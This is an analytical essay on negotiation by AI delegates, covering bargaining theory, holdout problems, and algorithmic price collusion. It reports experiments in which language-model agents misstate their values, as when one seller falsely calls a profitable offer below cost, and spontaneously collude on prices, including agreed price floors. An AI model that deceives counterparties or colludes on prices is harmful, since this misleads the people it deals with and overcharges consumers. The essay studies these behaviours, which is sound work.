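A delegate that knows exactly what its principal wants still has to reach an agreement with somebody else's delegate. A sale between one buyer and one seller can fail even when both would gain from it. The van's route needs the consent of ten households, which brings additional problems.

Suppose the owner of a bicycle would accept as little as $40 and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between makes both better off. The gains from trade are $30, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. Their delegates have to find out that a sale is worthwhile and agree on a price, which determines how the owner and buyer split the $30.

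These two tasks conflict. If both delegates state their reservation prices, they know at once whether to trade. But if the buyer's delegate admits that she would pay $70, the seller's delegate can hold out for $69. If the buyer's delegate pretends that her limit is $50, she may pay less for this bicycle, but she will miss one whose owner won't accept less than $55.

### Why honesty doesn't pay

In one simple procedure, each delegate secretly submits one price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Each side knows only its own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

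A buyer who values the bicycle at $60 and faces an honest seller gains $9 on average by bidding $60, but $12 by bidding $40. She loses some deals with the lower bid, but pays less in the others. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than his true minimum.

The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. A seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 25, and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 8.33. The owner who would accept $40 therefore asks for $51.67. The buyer who would pay $70 bids $55 and gets the bicycle for $53.33. A buyer who would pay $60 bids only $48.33, so there is no sale, even though one would have left the two sides $20 better off in total. Trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25.

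### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better procedure could rescue some failed sales in other cases, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can rescue them all. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Each side knows its own value but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
- Each value could lie anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither side can always be sure that a trade is worthwhile.
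- Both sides care only about their average gain, and either can stay out if it expects to lose.
- Nobody outside the bargain adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the two sides trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's and never otherwise.

The theorem covers every procedure, however many rounds it has. For any procedure, a trusted coordinator could ask both sides for their values in confidence and then play the strategies they would have used. Anyone who gained by lying to the coordinator would also have gained by changing strategy in the original procedure. Every procedure therefore has the same results as one with honest reports, so it is enough to prove that no procedure with honest reports produces every worthwhile trade.

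The obstacle is the subsidy needed to make honesty the best strategy for both sides. One solution is to charge the buyer only the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's full value, so that neither can improve the price by lying. But the bicycle's buyer would then pay $40 and its owner would receive $70, so somebody else would have to add $30. If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the smallest subsidy that works averages $16.67 per pair, which equals the average gain from trade.

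### How much is lost

In the standard case, both values lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If all worthwhile trades happened, the average gain per pair would be 1/6, counting pairs that shouldn't trade as zero.

Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that, without a subsidy, the trades that happen must be worth at least 1/2 on average. All the worthwhile trades together average only 1/3, so some of the small ones have to go. If trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least k, the average rises to (1 + 2k)/3, which reaches 1/2 when k = 1/4. The expected gain per pair is then

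1/6 − k²/2 + k³/3 = 9/64,

or about 84 percent of the possible 1/6. About 44 percent of worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones worth least.

The midpoint procedure achieves this maximum if delegates use the strategies that Chatterjee and Samuelson found. They may not, because the procedure has other equilibria, including some with no trade. A broker who controlled the bargaining and wanted to maximize profit would allow only trades worth at least 1/2, which would cut the total gain to half of what is possible. A platform that both delegates had to use could be such a broker.

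The 84 percent figure is specific to this case. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that for any independent values, the best procedure achieves at least half of the possible gains. In some cases it achieves hardly more than half.

### What cheap computing leaves unsolved

Krier expects delegates to negotiate for pennies, but the theorem assumes that making offers costs nothing. Private information can therefore block worthwhile deals even in the costless bargaining that the Coase theorem describes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that as agents become more capable, incentives to keep information private will limit what they share more than difficulty communicating will.

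A central system that has to ask people for their values and let them opt out faces the same limit, since it is in effect the trusted coordinator. It could avoid the loss by making participation compulsory, which is a real advantage for a central system. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet on procedures that achieve every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. However, some people who know their own values would expect to do worse under these procedures than with no trade, so they may object to being forced to take part.

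Bargaining is easier for delegates in markets with many buyers and sellers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a procedure by the economist McAfee that drops the least valuable trade if necessary and uses that pair's bids to set the prices for everyone else. Traders then do best by bidding honestly, and the market loses at most one low-value trade. The problem is most serious for one-off deals, such as the sale of an unusual house.

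It can also help if a delegate knows less about its own principal. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, considers a buyer who learns only whether her value is above 1/3 and a seller who learns only whether his cost is below 2/3. If they trade at a price of 1/2 whenever both answers are yes, they achieve 88.9 percent of the possible gains. Slightly finer information raises this to about 97.5 percent. But a buyer whose true value is 0.4 sometimes pays 0.5, so she would want to tell her delegate more. A delegate's ordinary misunderstandings wouldn't help in the same way, because the scheme depends on carefully chosen gaps in its knowledge.

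### Proving what a principal wants

The theorem would no longer apply if both sides knew both values, and delegates might make this possible by proving their principals' values to each other. A buyer who can pay only $50 would like to prove it, so that the seller stops asking for $60. The seller then assumes that buyers who prove nothing can pay more, which gives a buyer who can pay only $55 a reason to prove her limit too. This continues until only the buyers with the highest values stay silent, and the seller can infer their values from their silence.

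*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) explains how this process can fail. In its example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors verify its army's strength, but the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point. Similarly, a family that showed a landlord its bank records to prove what it could afford might also reveal that its current lease was about to end. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the general problem that people can't credibly promise not to exploit information once they have seen it.

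DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each agent disclose its information only to an agent whose program commits it to using that information as agreed. An agent that refuses to commit learns nothing and is punished. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that every efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium if both sides expect at least as much as they could get under punishment. Inefficient outcomes can also be equilibria, so the agents still have to settle on a good one. In 2023, they described the abilities this requires as out of reach for systems of the time.

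Even a perfect proof of a delegate's instructions wouldn't prove what its principal wants. If the newborn's parents know that their delegate will show its instructions to the carrier, they have a reason to write $25 instead of $15. Proof works better for facts that can be checked against independent evidence, such as income or a rival offer, than for how much someone minds noise.

### When agents know each other's values

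Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested what AI agents do with this information by giving it to them directly. In the main experiments, copies of each of ten models dealt with one another, with instructions to maximize their own gains. At the lowest level of disclosure, agents knew only their own values. At the highest, they knew everybody's exactly. The middle level, called coarse, depended on the setting:

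- **Resource trade:** two agents each held plenty of a good that the other valued more, and they could exchange up to eight messages. Coarse information told each agent which good the other preferred.
- **Single-good bargaining:** a buyer and a seller took turns in proposing a price. Coarse information told them whether any price would benefit both.
- **Double auctions:** three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The program paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, and so on down, and pairs traded at the midpoint until a bid fell short. Coarse information ranked the buyers by value and the sellers by cost.

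The table gives the share of the possible gains that agents achieved.

| Setting | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Resource trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Resource trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Resource trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Double auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Double auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
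| Double auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Double auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Full information lowered the gains in double auctions for nine of the ten models. Sellers asked for more above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with nine. The ranking still paired the right buyers and sellers, but many bids fell short of the asks. For example, if both sides know that a good costs the seller $20 and is worth $80 to the buyer, the seller might ask for $70 and the buyer bid $30, and they would miss a $60 gain. They know they should trade, but not how to divide the gain. These agents also had only one try, whereas real delegates could often revise their offers.

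In resource trade, the losses came with more of what Erdogan and colleagues call extractive counteroffers, which increase the proposer's gain but reduce the other side's gain and the total. In one of their markets, agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. Agent B has one unit of X and two of Y, and values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. Swapping two X for two Y gains A 20 and B 180, or 200 in total. If A instead offers one X for two Y and B accepts, A gains 65 and B gains 85, but the total falls to 150. With coarse information, A knows that B prefers X but can't be sure B would accept this offer, but with exact values, A can calculate that B still gains.

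When the second agent had more scope for this, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percent of the possible total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 also made extractive counteroffers, but knowing the exact values improved its proposals so much that both sides gained. Full information also raised the gains for nine models when they traded ten goods instead of two, with GPT-5.1 going from 63.8 to 80.4 percent. A negotiation over a flat's rent, furniture, repairs and moving date may be more like the ten-good trades.

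When agents bargained over a single good with four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70 to 93 percent but made the agreements much less equal. With two messages, the second agent can only accept or refuse the first agent's offer. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took an average of 69 percent of the gain with coarse information and 97 percent with full information.

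Agents also lost deals by withholding their values. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that the offer was profitable. The buyer, whose value was 26.6, raised its offer to 26, but the seller refused and both got nothing.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator, a third copy of the model that proposed the trade with the highest total gain, which both agents could accept or reject. With full information, the mediator came close to the maximum gain, which favours a central system that knows everyone's values. But the experimenters supplied the true values, so the principals had no chance to exaggerate. Direct negotiation in the same markets worked better with coarse information, and it beat the mediator when less information was available.

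### Choosing a tough delegate

The theorem assumes that both sides misstate their values whenever they benefit from doing so. Two honest delegates would complete every worthwhile trade, but either principal could then gain by switching to a less honest one. A principal can also gain from a delegate that can't easily make concessions. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), and his later *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* repeats its claim that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". If a buyer's delegate can't go above $50, the seller has to choose between $50 and no sale.

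Hadfield and Koh note that people often want to send someone to bargain for them who is less desperate for a deal than they are. With human representatives, they are limited to the people available, but they could in principle give an AI delegate almost any preferences. Hadfield and Koh warn that people could compete by choosing ever tougher delegates until the gains from trade disappear.

Suppose a sale is worth $60 in total to the two sides. Two gentle delegates split it equally. A tough delegate insists on $40 and gets it from a gentle one, but two tough delegates reach no deal. If nobody can see the other side's choice in advance, the equilibrium is for a third of principals to choose tough delegates. One sale in nine then fails, and each principal averages $26.67 instead of the $30 they would get if every delegate were gentle. If tough delegates insist on $50, two thirds of principals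 choose them and four sales in nine fail. Some principals still choose gentle delegates because, against a tough opponent, a gentle delegate gets something and a tough one gets nothing. This keeps some deals from failing, but the failures can still destroy much of the gain from trade.

Tough bargainers don't always close fewer deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. o3 took 77 percent of the gain in the deals it made and closed 96 percent of the worthwhile ones, more than any other seller. It could do both because it lowered its price quickly after the high opening. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and got the smallest share of the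 gain and the fewest deals.

Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closer to what Hadfield and Koh fear. As a seller, it conceded slowly and closed only 92 percent of worthwhile deals, the lowest rate of any seller. Yet it captured 67 percent of all available gains, compared with 55 percent for GPT-4.1, which closed 95 percent. A seller choosing between them would prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though more worthwhile deals would fail.

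## Bargains that involve many people

When two tough delegates fail to agree, only their own principals lose. But the van's route needs the consent of ten households, so one stubborn delegate can spoil the deal for everyone. The households also can't make separate deals, because a van that passes one house passes all of them. Quiet on the street is therefore a public good, which nobody can buy for one house alone.

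How such a bargain fails depends on who holds the right. Once the baby sleeps through, the households would accept $5.50 in total and the carrier would pay up to $12. If every household has a right to quiet, each can hold out for a larger part of the $6.50 gain. If they all ask for a dollar more than their true minimum, the total comes to $15.50, which is more than the carrier would pay, so the van takes the detour.

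If the carrier has a right to make noise, the households have to pay it jointly to take a detour, and each has a reason to free ride by letting the others pay. Free riding does the most damage when a harm is small for each person but affects many. Suppose the noise costs each of 1,000 households two cents a morning. Together they lose $20, which is more than the detour costs, but each can avoid contributing by having its delegate report that the household doesn't mind the noise.

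Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, describes the same pattern in a town with a polluting factory. Residents exaggerate their dislike of pollution if they can forbid it and understate that dislike if they have to pay to stop it. Both incentives remain even when negotiating is easy. A central system can avoid both problems because it can act without everyone's consent.

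### Krier's bargaining club

Krier proposes a voluntary club to deal with holdouts. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. He argues that homeowners then do best by being honest, because overstating their minimum risks killing the deal and, since everyone receives a "common clearing price", "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

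Suppose a developer needs three plots of land for a project worth $120,000, and the owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. That adds up to $90,000, so the project should go ahead, but whether it does depends on how the club pays the owners.

If each owner is paid the minimum they state, each gains by overstating it. The first owner could claim 35 instead of 10, and the total would still be only 115. But if all three add 15, the total is 135 and the developer rejects the deal.

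A common price has to be at least 60, or the third owner won't sell. Three payments of 60 total 180, so the project fails even if everyone is honest. A common price doesn't guarantee honesty either. If the project is worth 240 and the highest stated minimum sets the price, the third owner can raise everyone's payment to 80 by claiming a minimum of 80.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme does make honesty the best strategy. It pays each owner the highest figure they could have stated without stopping the project, given what the others stated. The first owner receives 120 − 80 = 40, the second 120 − 70 = 50, and the third 120 − 30 = 90. Owners can't change their own payments by lying, but they can cause a sale they would regret or lose one they would want. The payments again add up to 180, so somebody has to provide the missing 60.

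The shortfall is the project's gain multiplied by one less than the number of owners, so a project with ten owners and the same gain of 30 would need a subsidy of 270. Owners can also cheat together. If the first two both claim they would accept a payment of zero, the payments they receive rise to 60 each and the third owner's rises to 120.

*Second-Best Mechanisms for Land Assembly and Hold-Out Problems* (Grossman, Pincus and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that needs no subsidy. Developers bid in an auction, and the owners divide the price in shares fixed beforehand. The sale goes ahead only if every owner's share covers their stated minimum. Owners can't increase their shares by lying, alone or as a group, so they can safely state their true minimums.

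With equal shares, however, a price of 120 gives each owner 40, and the third refuses. The project would again have to bring in 180 for all three to agree. If an assessor had set the shares at 15, 25 and 60 percent, the owners would receive 18, 30 and 72, and all would agree to sell at 120. If the assessor had given the third owner only 45 percent, that owner would receive 54 and block the sale.

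Grossman and colleagues proved that, under some regularity conditions, no rule does better than this one if participation must be voluntary, the rule must pay for itself and honesty must be the best strategy whatever others do. Some worthwhile projects still fail under it, so a club can make honesty the best strategy, as Krier claims, but can't also guarantee that every worthwhile project goes ahead without a subsidy. To choose good shares, somebody also needs a fair idea of what each property is worth to its owner, which the delegates were supposed to find out.

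### Larger groups

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that the problem gets worse as groups grow. They consider a group making a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where each member's gain or loss from a yes is known only to that member. If these values are independent, under mild conditions the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile change goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that a yes would be efficient.

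For example, suppose the minimum each household in a large town would accept for a noisy delivery route is either $2 or $10, with equal probability, and the carrier would pay up to $8 per household. The average minimum is $6, so the route is almost certainly worthwhile. But a household that would accept $2 can claim it needs $10, and one claim hardly affects the decision. The household will be honest only if it receives about as much as it would by claiming $10. The carrier therefore has to pay nearly everybody $10, which it can't afford. If it offers less, the households that really need $10 refuse.

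The carrier could instead offer each household a fixed sum on condition that all accept, so that any one household could block the deal. This removes the reason to lie, but Kominers and Weyl calculate in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* that if each of 100 owners accepts with probability 0.95, the chance that all accept is below 1 percent.

Real groups have had similar trouble. An oil reservoir often lies under land owned by several people, who can get more out of it by running it as a single operation. They rarely fully agreed to do so, according to research cited in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000). In 1975, more than a century after the first US discovery of oil, as many as 60 percent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent in Texas were still not completely under joint operation, though people generally agreed that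 joint operation was efficient.

Some public goods are an important exception. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) shows that a large group can pay for a public good voluntarily if the good's cost grows more slowly than the square root of the number of people. The most the group can collect grows at about that rate, so a town 100 times larger can raise only about ten times as much. This may be enough for shared software that costs the same however many people use it. But the compensation for a nuisance usually grows in proportion to the number of people affected, which is too fast for voluntary payments to cover.

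Competition between sellers also helps, but only if the buyer can replace individual sellers. Suppose each owner has an even chance of accepting an offer. The builder of a road with ten sections, each of which can cross any one of ten plots, has a 99 percent chance of getting the land, but a developer who can choose among ten sites and needs all ten plots on one of them has about a 1 percent chance.

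The theorem also depends on people's values being independent. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer 1998) shows that if values are correlated, a mediator can reach the efficient decision in large groups even though everyone has a veto. The mediator pays people who report severe harm only if everybody else reports it too. Someone who suffers little harm thinks it unlikely that everybody else will report severe harm, so they have hardly any reason to lie.

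The payments would be very strange, though, and few people would call them compensation. Suppose there are 100 households, severe harm costs a household $10, the plant nearly always runs, and the proportion of badly affected households is equally likely to be anything from none to all. A household that reports severe harm would then receive about $500 if all 100 reported it and nothing otherwise. Each badly affected household would put its chance of being paid at about 2 percent, so it would break even on average.

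Neeman's solution is to divide the right. If the factory may pollute up to some level and residents may refuse anything above it, the residents have reasons both to exaggerate their dislike of pollution and to play it down, and at a suitable level these can balance. Similarly, the carrier might have a right to use the street three mornings a week. The initial right then affects whether people reach an efficient agreement, as well as who pays. But lawmakers need a rough idea of everyone's values to choose the level, and sometimes no level works without a little coercion.

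### Taxing the stated price

Krier would discourage absurd demands with an "option fee", a regular charge equal to a percentage of the price an owner claims. The idea comes from the economist Arnold Harberger, who proposed in 1962 that owners declare what their property is worth, pay tax on that figure, and sell to anyone who offers that amount. Without the duty to sell, the tax would encourage owners to declare too little. *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) suggests a rate of 5 to 10 percent a year for most assets.

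According to the book *Radical Markets*, owners do best to declare what their property is really worth to them when the tax rate equals the chance that a buyer will turn up within the year. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 to its owner, and the tax rate and that chance are both 5 percent. Declaring $1,000 more would raise the owner's expected sale proceeds by $50, but it would also raise the tax by $50.

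Holdouts are harder to deter because an owner may know that a particular developer wants the plot. A sale is then almost certain, so raising the price by $1,000 earns the owner nearly $1,000 more and adds only $50 in tax. The tax therefore works only if owners must commit to a price before they hear about the project. But a price for quiet that the parents declared in January would not reflect a baby born in March. Krier wants delegates to update prices continuously, which would let the parents raise their price after the birth, but any household could also raise its price after hearing about the carrier.

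Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) objects that some people would demand more for their property than they would pay for it, and the tax holds them to the lower price. The parents who would demand $15 for a quiet morning but pay only $6 are in this position. They would owe tax every day to keep something they had no wish to sell.

Krier also suggests that any coalition that blocks a project should compensate everyone who loses because it was blocked. But owners who have to pay for refusing would no longer have a full right to refuse. Somebody would also have to measure the losses, and people who expected compensation would have a reason to exaggerate them.

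### Giving up the veto

A majority vote prevents one owner from blocking a project. Suppose the three owners value their land at 10, 20 and 60. If the developer offers them 40 each, the first two accept and outvote the third, who loses 20, and the project creates a total gain of 30. But the same rule would approve a project worth only 75. At 25 each, the first two owners gain 15 and 5, while the third loses 35. The sale destroys 15 of value because the land was worth 90 to its owners.

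The organizer can make wrong decisions rarer by raising or lowering the number of votes required, but has to know how people's values vary to choose the right number. Kominers and Weyl note that this problem affects votes like those that landowners in eighteenth-century Britain held on whether to enclose farmland.

Majority rule also changes people's reasons for lying without removing them. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (Valvassori Bolgȇ, 2024) studies a proposer who chooses a public project and everybody's contributions but needs only a majority to approve. Some people may then want to overstate how much they want the project and others to understate it, and the best coalition for the proposer may leave out people with middling views.

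In *Concordance among holdouts* (2011), Kominers and Weyl propose a compromise in which owners can veto a sale together but not individually. Each owner's share of the proceeds matches their property's expected share of the total value, so the payment is an unbiased estimate of what the property is worth to them. It may still be far too low for someone with unusual reasons to stay. The scheme also needs a reliable way for the owners to decide together, and Kominers and Weyl accept that one may not be available.

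### Coalitions of delegates

Krier imagines the delegates of 10,000 residents joining together in a nanosecond and naming one price for a factory's extra pollution. This would greatly help people who now have no practical way to organize, and a poor neighbourhood could bargain as one party with a large company. However, the coalition would still have to work out what price to ask and how to divide the money, which is the club's problem again. It could also use its bargaining power against outsiders.

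Some people may stay out of a bargain even when nobody has private information. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, consider regions that reduce pollution for everyone's benefit, know everything about one another and can sign binding contracts. A region that contributes z units pays z²/2 and gets a benefit equal to the total contribution of all regions. A coalition of s regions does best if each member contributes s.

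If all four regions in the example cooperate, each contributes 4 and gains 16 − 8 = 8. If one stays out, the other three still do best by cooperating and contribute 3 each. The outsider contributes 1 and gains 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, while the others gain only 5.5 each. The first region to act therefore stays out, and the total gain falls from 32 to 26. With five regions, everyone joins, because a region that stayed out could no longer count on the other four to cooperate with each other. Faster negotiation wouldn't help the four regions, since they already negotiate without cost.

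Delegates may also make coordination harder. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that when agents negotiate thousands of copyright licences at once, each following its own rules, they can deadlock and license too little. Some harms are also hard to write into a contract. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that a firm's automation harms other firms through the product market, so the firm can't solve the problem by bargaining with its own workers. Firms could bargain with one another, but they can't verify how much their rivals automate.

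### Trading without prices

Imas and Krishnan tested how well language-model agents coordinate without money in groups of increasing size. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. An agent succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted. This is hard because the agent holding that good may want something else in exchange, so agents often need a chain of swaps.

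In Imas and Krishnan's experiments, barter worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The number of possible pairs rises from 28 among 8 agents to 66 among 12. A central planner that could see everyone's goods and wants did only slightly better. When agents could issue IOUs, they didn't start using them as money, even though they could explain in conversation why that would make sense. When the experimenters added an exchange with money, bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

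The planner's failure is weak evidence against central systems in general. An ordinary matching program with the same information could find the swaps almost instantly, so the problem was probably the language model's planning. The exchange is better evidence that delegates need common institutions, since the agents didn't create money on their own.

But a common price would not solve the problem of the van. When the price of tin rises, each firm can decide how much to buy. Ten households on one street all get the same amount of noise, so they can't each choose their own amount at a common price. For them all to want the same amount, each household would need its own price, based on how much it minds the noise, and would then have a reason to misreport how much it minds.

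### What a central system would need to know

The only information a central system needs to decide on the developer's project is whether the three owners' minimums add up to less than 120. In a large group, it may need even less.

Suppose vans could avoid a district of 10,000 households at a cost of $12,000 a day, or $1.20 per household. If the vans drove through, the one household in ten with a newborn would lose $15 and the others would lose 50 cents. The average loss would be $1.95, which is more than the cost of avoiding the district, so the vans should stay out. If the system got honest answers from a random sample of 400 households, it would usually estimate the average loss between $1.50 and $2.40. It would almost always make the right decision, even though it didn't know about most of the newborns. An average is much less reliable for a street with ten households, where one family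 can change the answer.

*Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) shows when a system needs people to report how much they value a public good. In a large group, if people's values are independent and their expected average is already known, the system can decide in advance with little risk. If something unknown affects everyone, such as how loud a new van is, it needs their reports. If no individual can veto the decision, the system can get honest reports by charging anyone whose report changes the decision for the loss this causes others. These charges leave the budget out of balance, but Hellwig proves that the imbalance becomes small in large groups. Delegates that coordinated their reports could still undermine the scheme.

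Compensating people requires much more knowledge. If the detour cost $25,000 a day, the vans should come through. Paying every household the average of $1.95 would leave each family with a newborn $13.05 short and give every other family $1.45 too much. To pay each family correctly, the system would have to identify those with newborns, and people would again have a reason to exaggerate.

Governments already face this difficulty when they use eminent domain, the power to take property in return for compensation. Kominers and Weyl warn that developers, who may know more than officials about what a site is worth to its owners, will propose projects where the official valuation is too low. Suppose the government values each of the three plots at 25, and a project is worth only 80. The developer pays 75 and gains 5, but the owners lose 15 in total. A central system that decided by averages would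 have to guard against such proposals, either by investigating each site or by giving the owners a joint veto.

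## Collusion among delegates

Collusion is coordination among competitors that moves prices away from the competitive level at other people's expense, as when shops set prices together and overcharge their customers. Sellers who can see one another's prices may be able to keep them high without a secret agreement or any other communication. Coordination can also be protective, as when landowners bargain as a group with a developer.

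### How high prices last without an agreement

Suppose two shops sell similar bicycles. Each makes $4,000 a week when they compete and $10,000 when both charge a high price. A shop that undercuts the other's high price takes most of the customers and makes $18,000 that week. The other shop then cuts its price too, and both go back to making $4,000. Compared with keeping the high price, the undercutter makes $8,000 more in the first week and $6,000 less every week afterward.

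Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor δ, which measures how much a shop values a dollar of profit next week compared with a dollar now. Let D be the weekly profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding and N the profit from competing. Keeping the price high is worth C/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is therefore at least as good if

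δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With profits of 18, 10 and 4, the threshold is 8/14, or about 0.57.

The discount factor can reflect uncertainty as well as impatience. If there is a 10 percent chance each week that this kind of bicycle permanently goes out of fashion, δ is 0.9. Keeping the price high is worth $100,000, and undercutting is worth only $54,000 if the rival reacts after a week. But if the rival takes six weeks to react, undercutting is worth about $105,600, so the high price won't last. In general, when rivals take k weeks to react, the high price lasts only if δᵏ reaches the threshold. Delegates that check prices every minute make k tiny, so undercutting hardly ever pays.

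Delegates could also make price cuts harder to see. A shop's delegate that haggles privately with each customer's delegate can give discounts that a rival may never find out about. Collusion is therefore a greater danger where sellers post prices publicly than where they negotiate each sale.

The condition shows only that high prices can last. Competing every week is also stable, because neither shop gains by raising its price alone. Whether sellers keep prices high or compete depends on how they learn and behave, and researchers have studied this mostly by experiment.

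### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known early experiment, which used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest value in the table, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table. The programs consistently learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both gradually returned to high prices.

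The programs needed about a million steps to settle, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). If prices changed once an hour, that would take 114 years. More advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster, but only in some runs. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) gives other reasons for doubt. Collusion disappeared when Q-learning programs tried enough random prices, and it broke down when researchers moved trained programs to a different market. There is also little evidence that many firms use Q-learning to set prices.

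*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that choose such software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

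In an earlier working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9 percent at stations with local competitors and had no effect at stations without any. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins did not change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. Better demand forecasting should have helped stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

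The rise in margins at German fuel stations does not show that separate algorithms learned to cooperate. Harrington (2024), who studies pricing software sold by outside developers, notes that many of the stations used software from one company, a2i Systems. The software's design may partly explain the rise.

### Language models told to earn profit

Language models removed the need for a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and didn't mention cooperation, retaliation, or that the rival was also a computer program.

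The competitive price in this market was $1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged $1.92. Fish and her co-authors ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. One prompt, which repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, led to profits close to a monopolist's. The other, which mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, led to an average price of about $1.69. This small change in wording had a large effect, but average prices were above the competitive level with both prompts.

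The agents' notes often warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the experimenters rewound some markets and replaced an agent's notes with ones that recommended avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, so its stated fear of retaliation was at least part of the reason for the high prices, as in the bicycle example.

In auctions, agents showed almost no collusion when their prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often. Two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have driven their bids up to its full value. Agents given that prompt bid almost the full value and made an average profit of 0.6 percent of it. Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments often bid far less and made an average of 11.5 percent.

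Sellers can also collude without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models chose how much of several products to supply. They divided the market between them without instructions to do so.

### The record in 2026

More capable models still collude. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), groups of three to eight agents sold a product that they all bought at a wholesale price of 10, and each agent aimed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

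The explicit price floors are clear evidence of collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price. Anthropic doesn't report how far above 10 the prices were or how many runs ended without collusion, so the experiment doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

Communication didn't always help Anthropic's agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, but all do worse if everyone does. The agents in one such game could talk to one another, but they still settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

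Other experiments in 2026 help clarify when collusion fails. In February, Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had led to near-monopoly profits. The average price across 21 runs was $1.79, about 22 percent above the competitive price but below the monopoly price.

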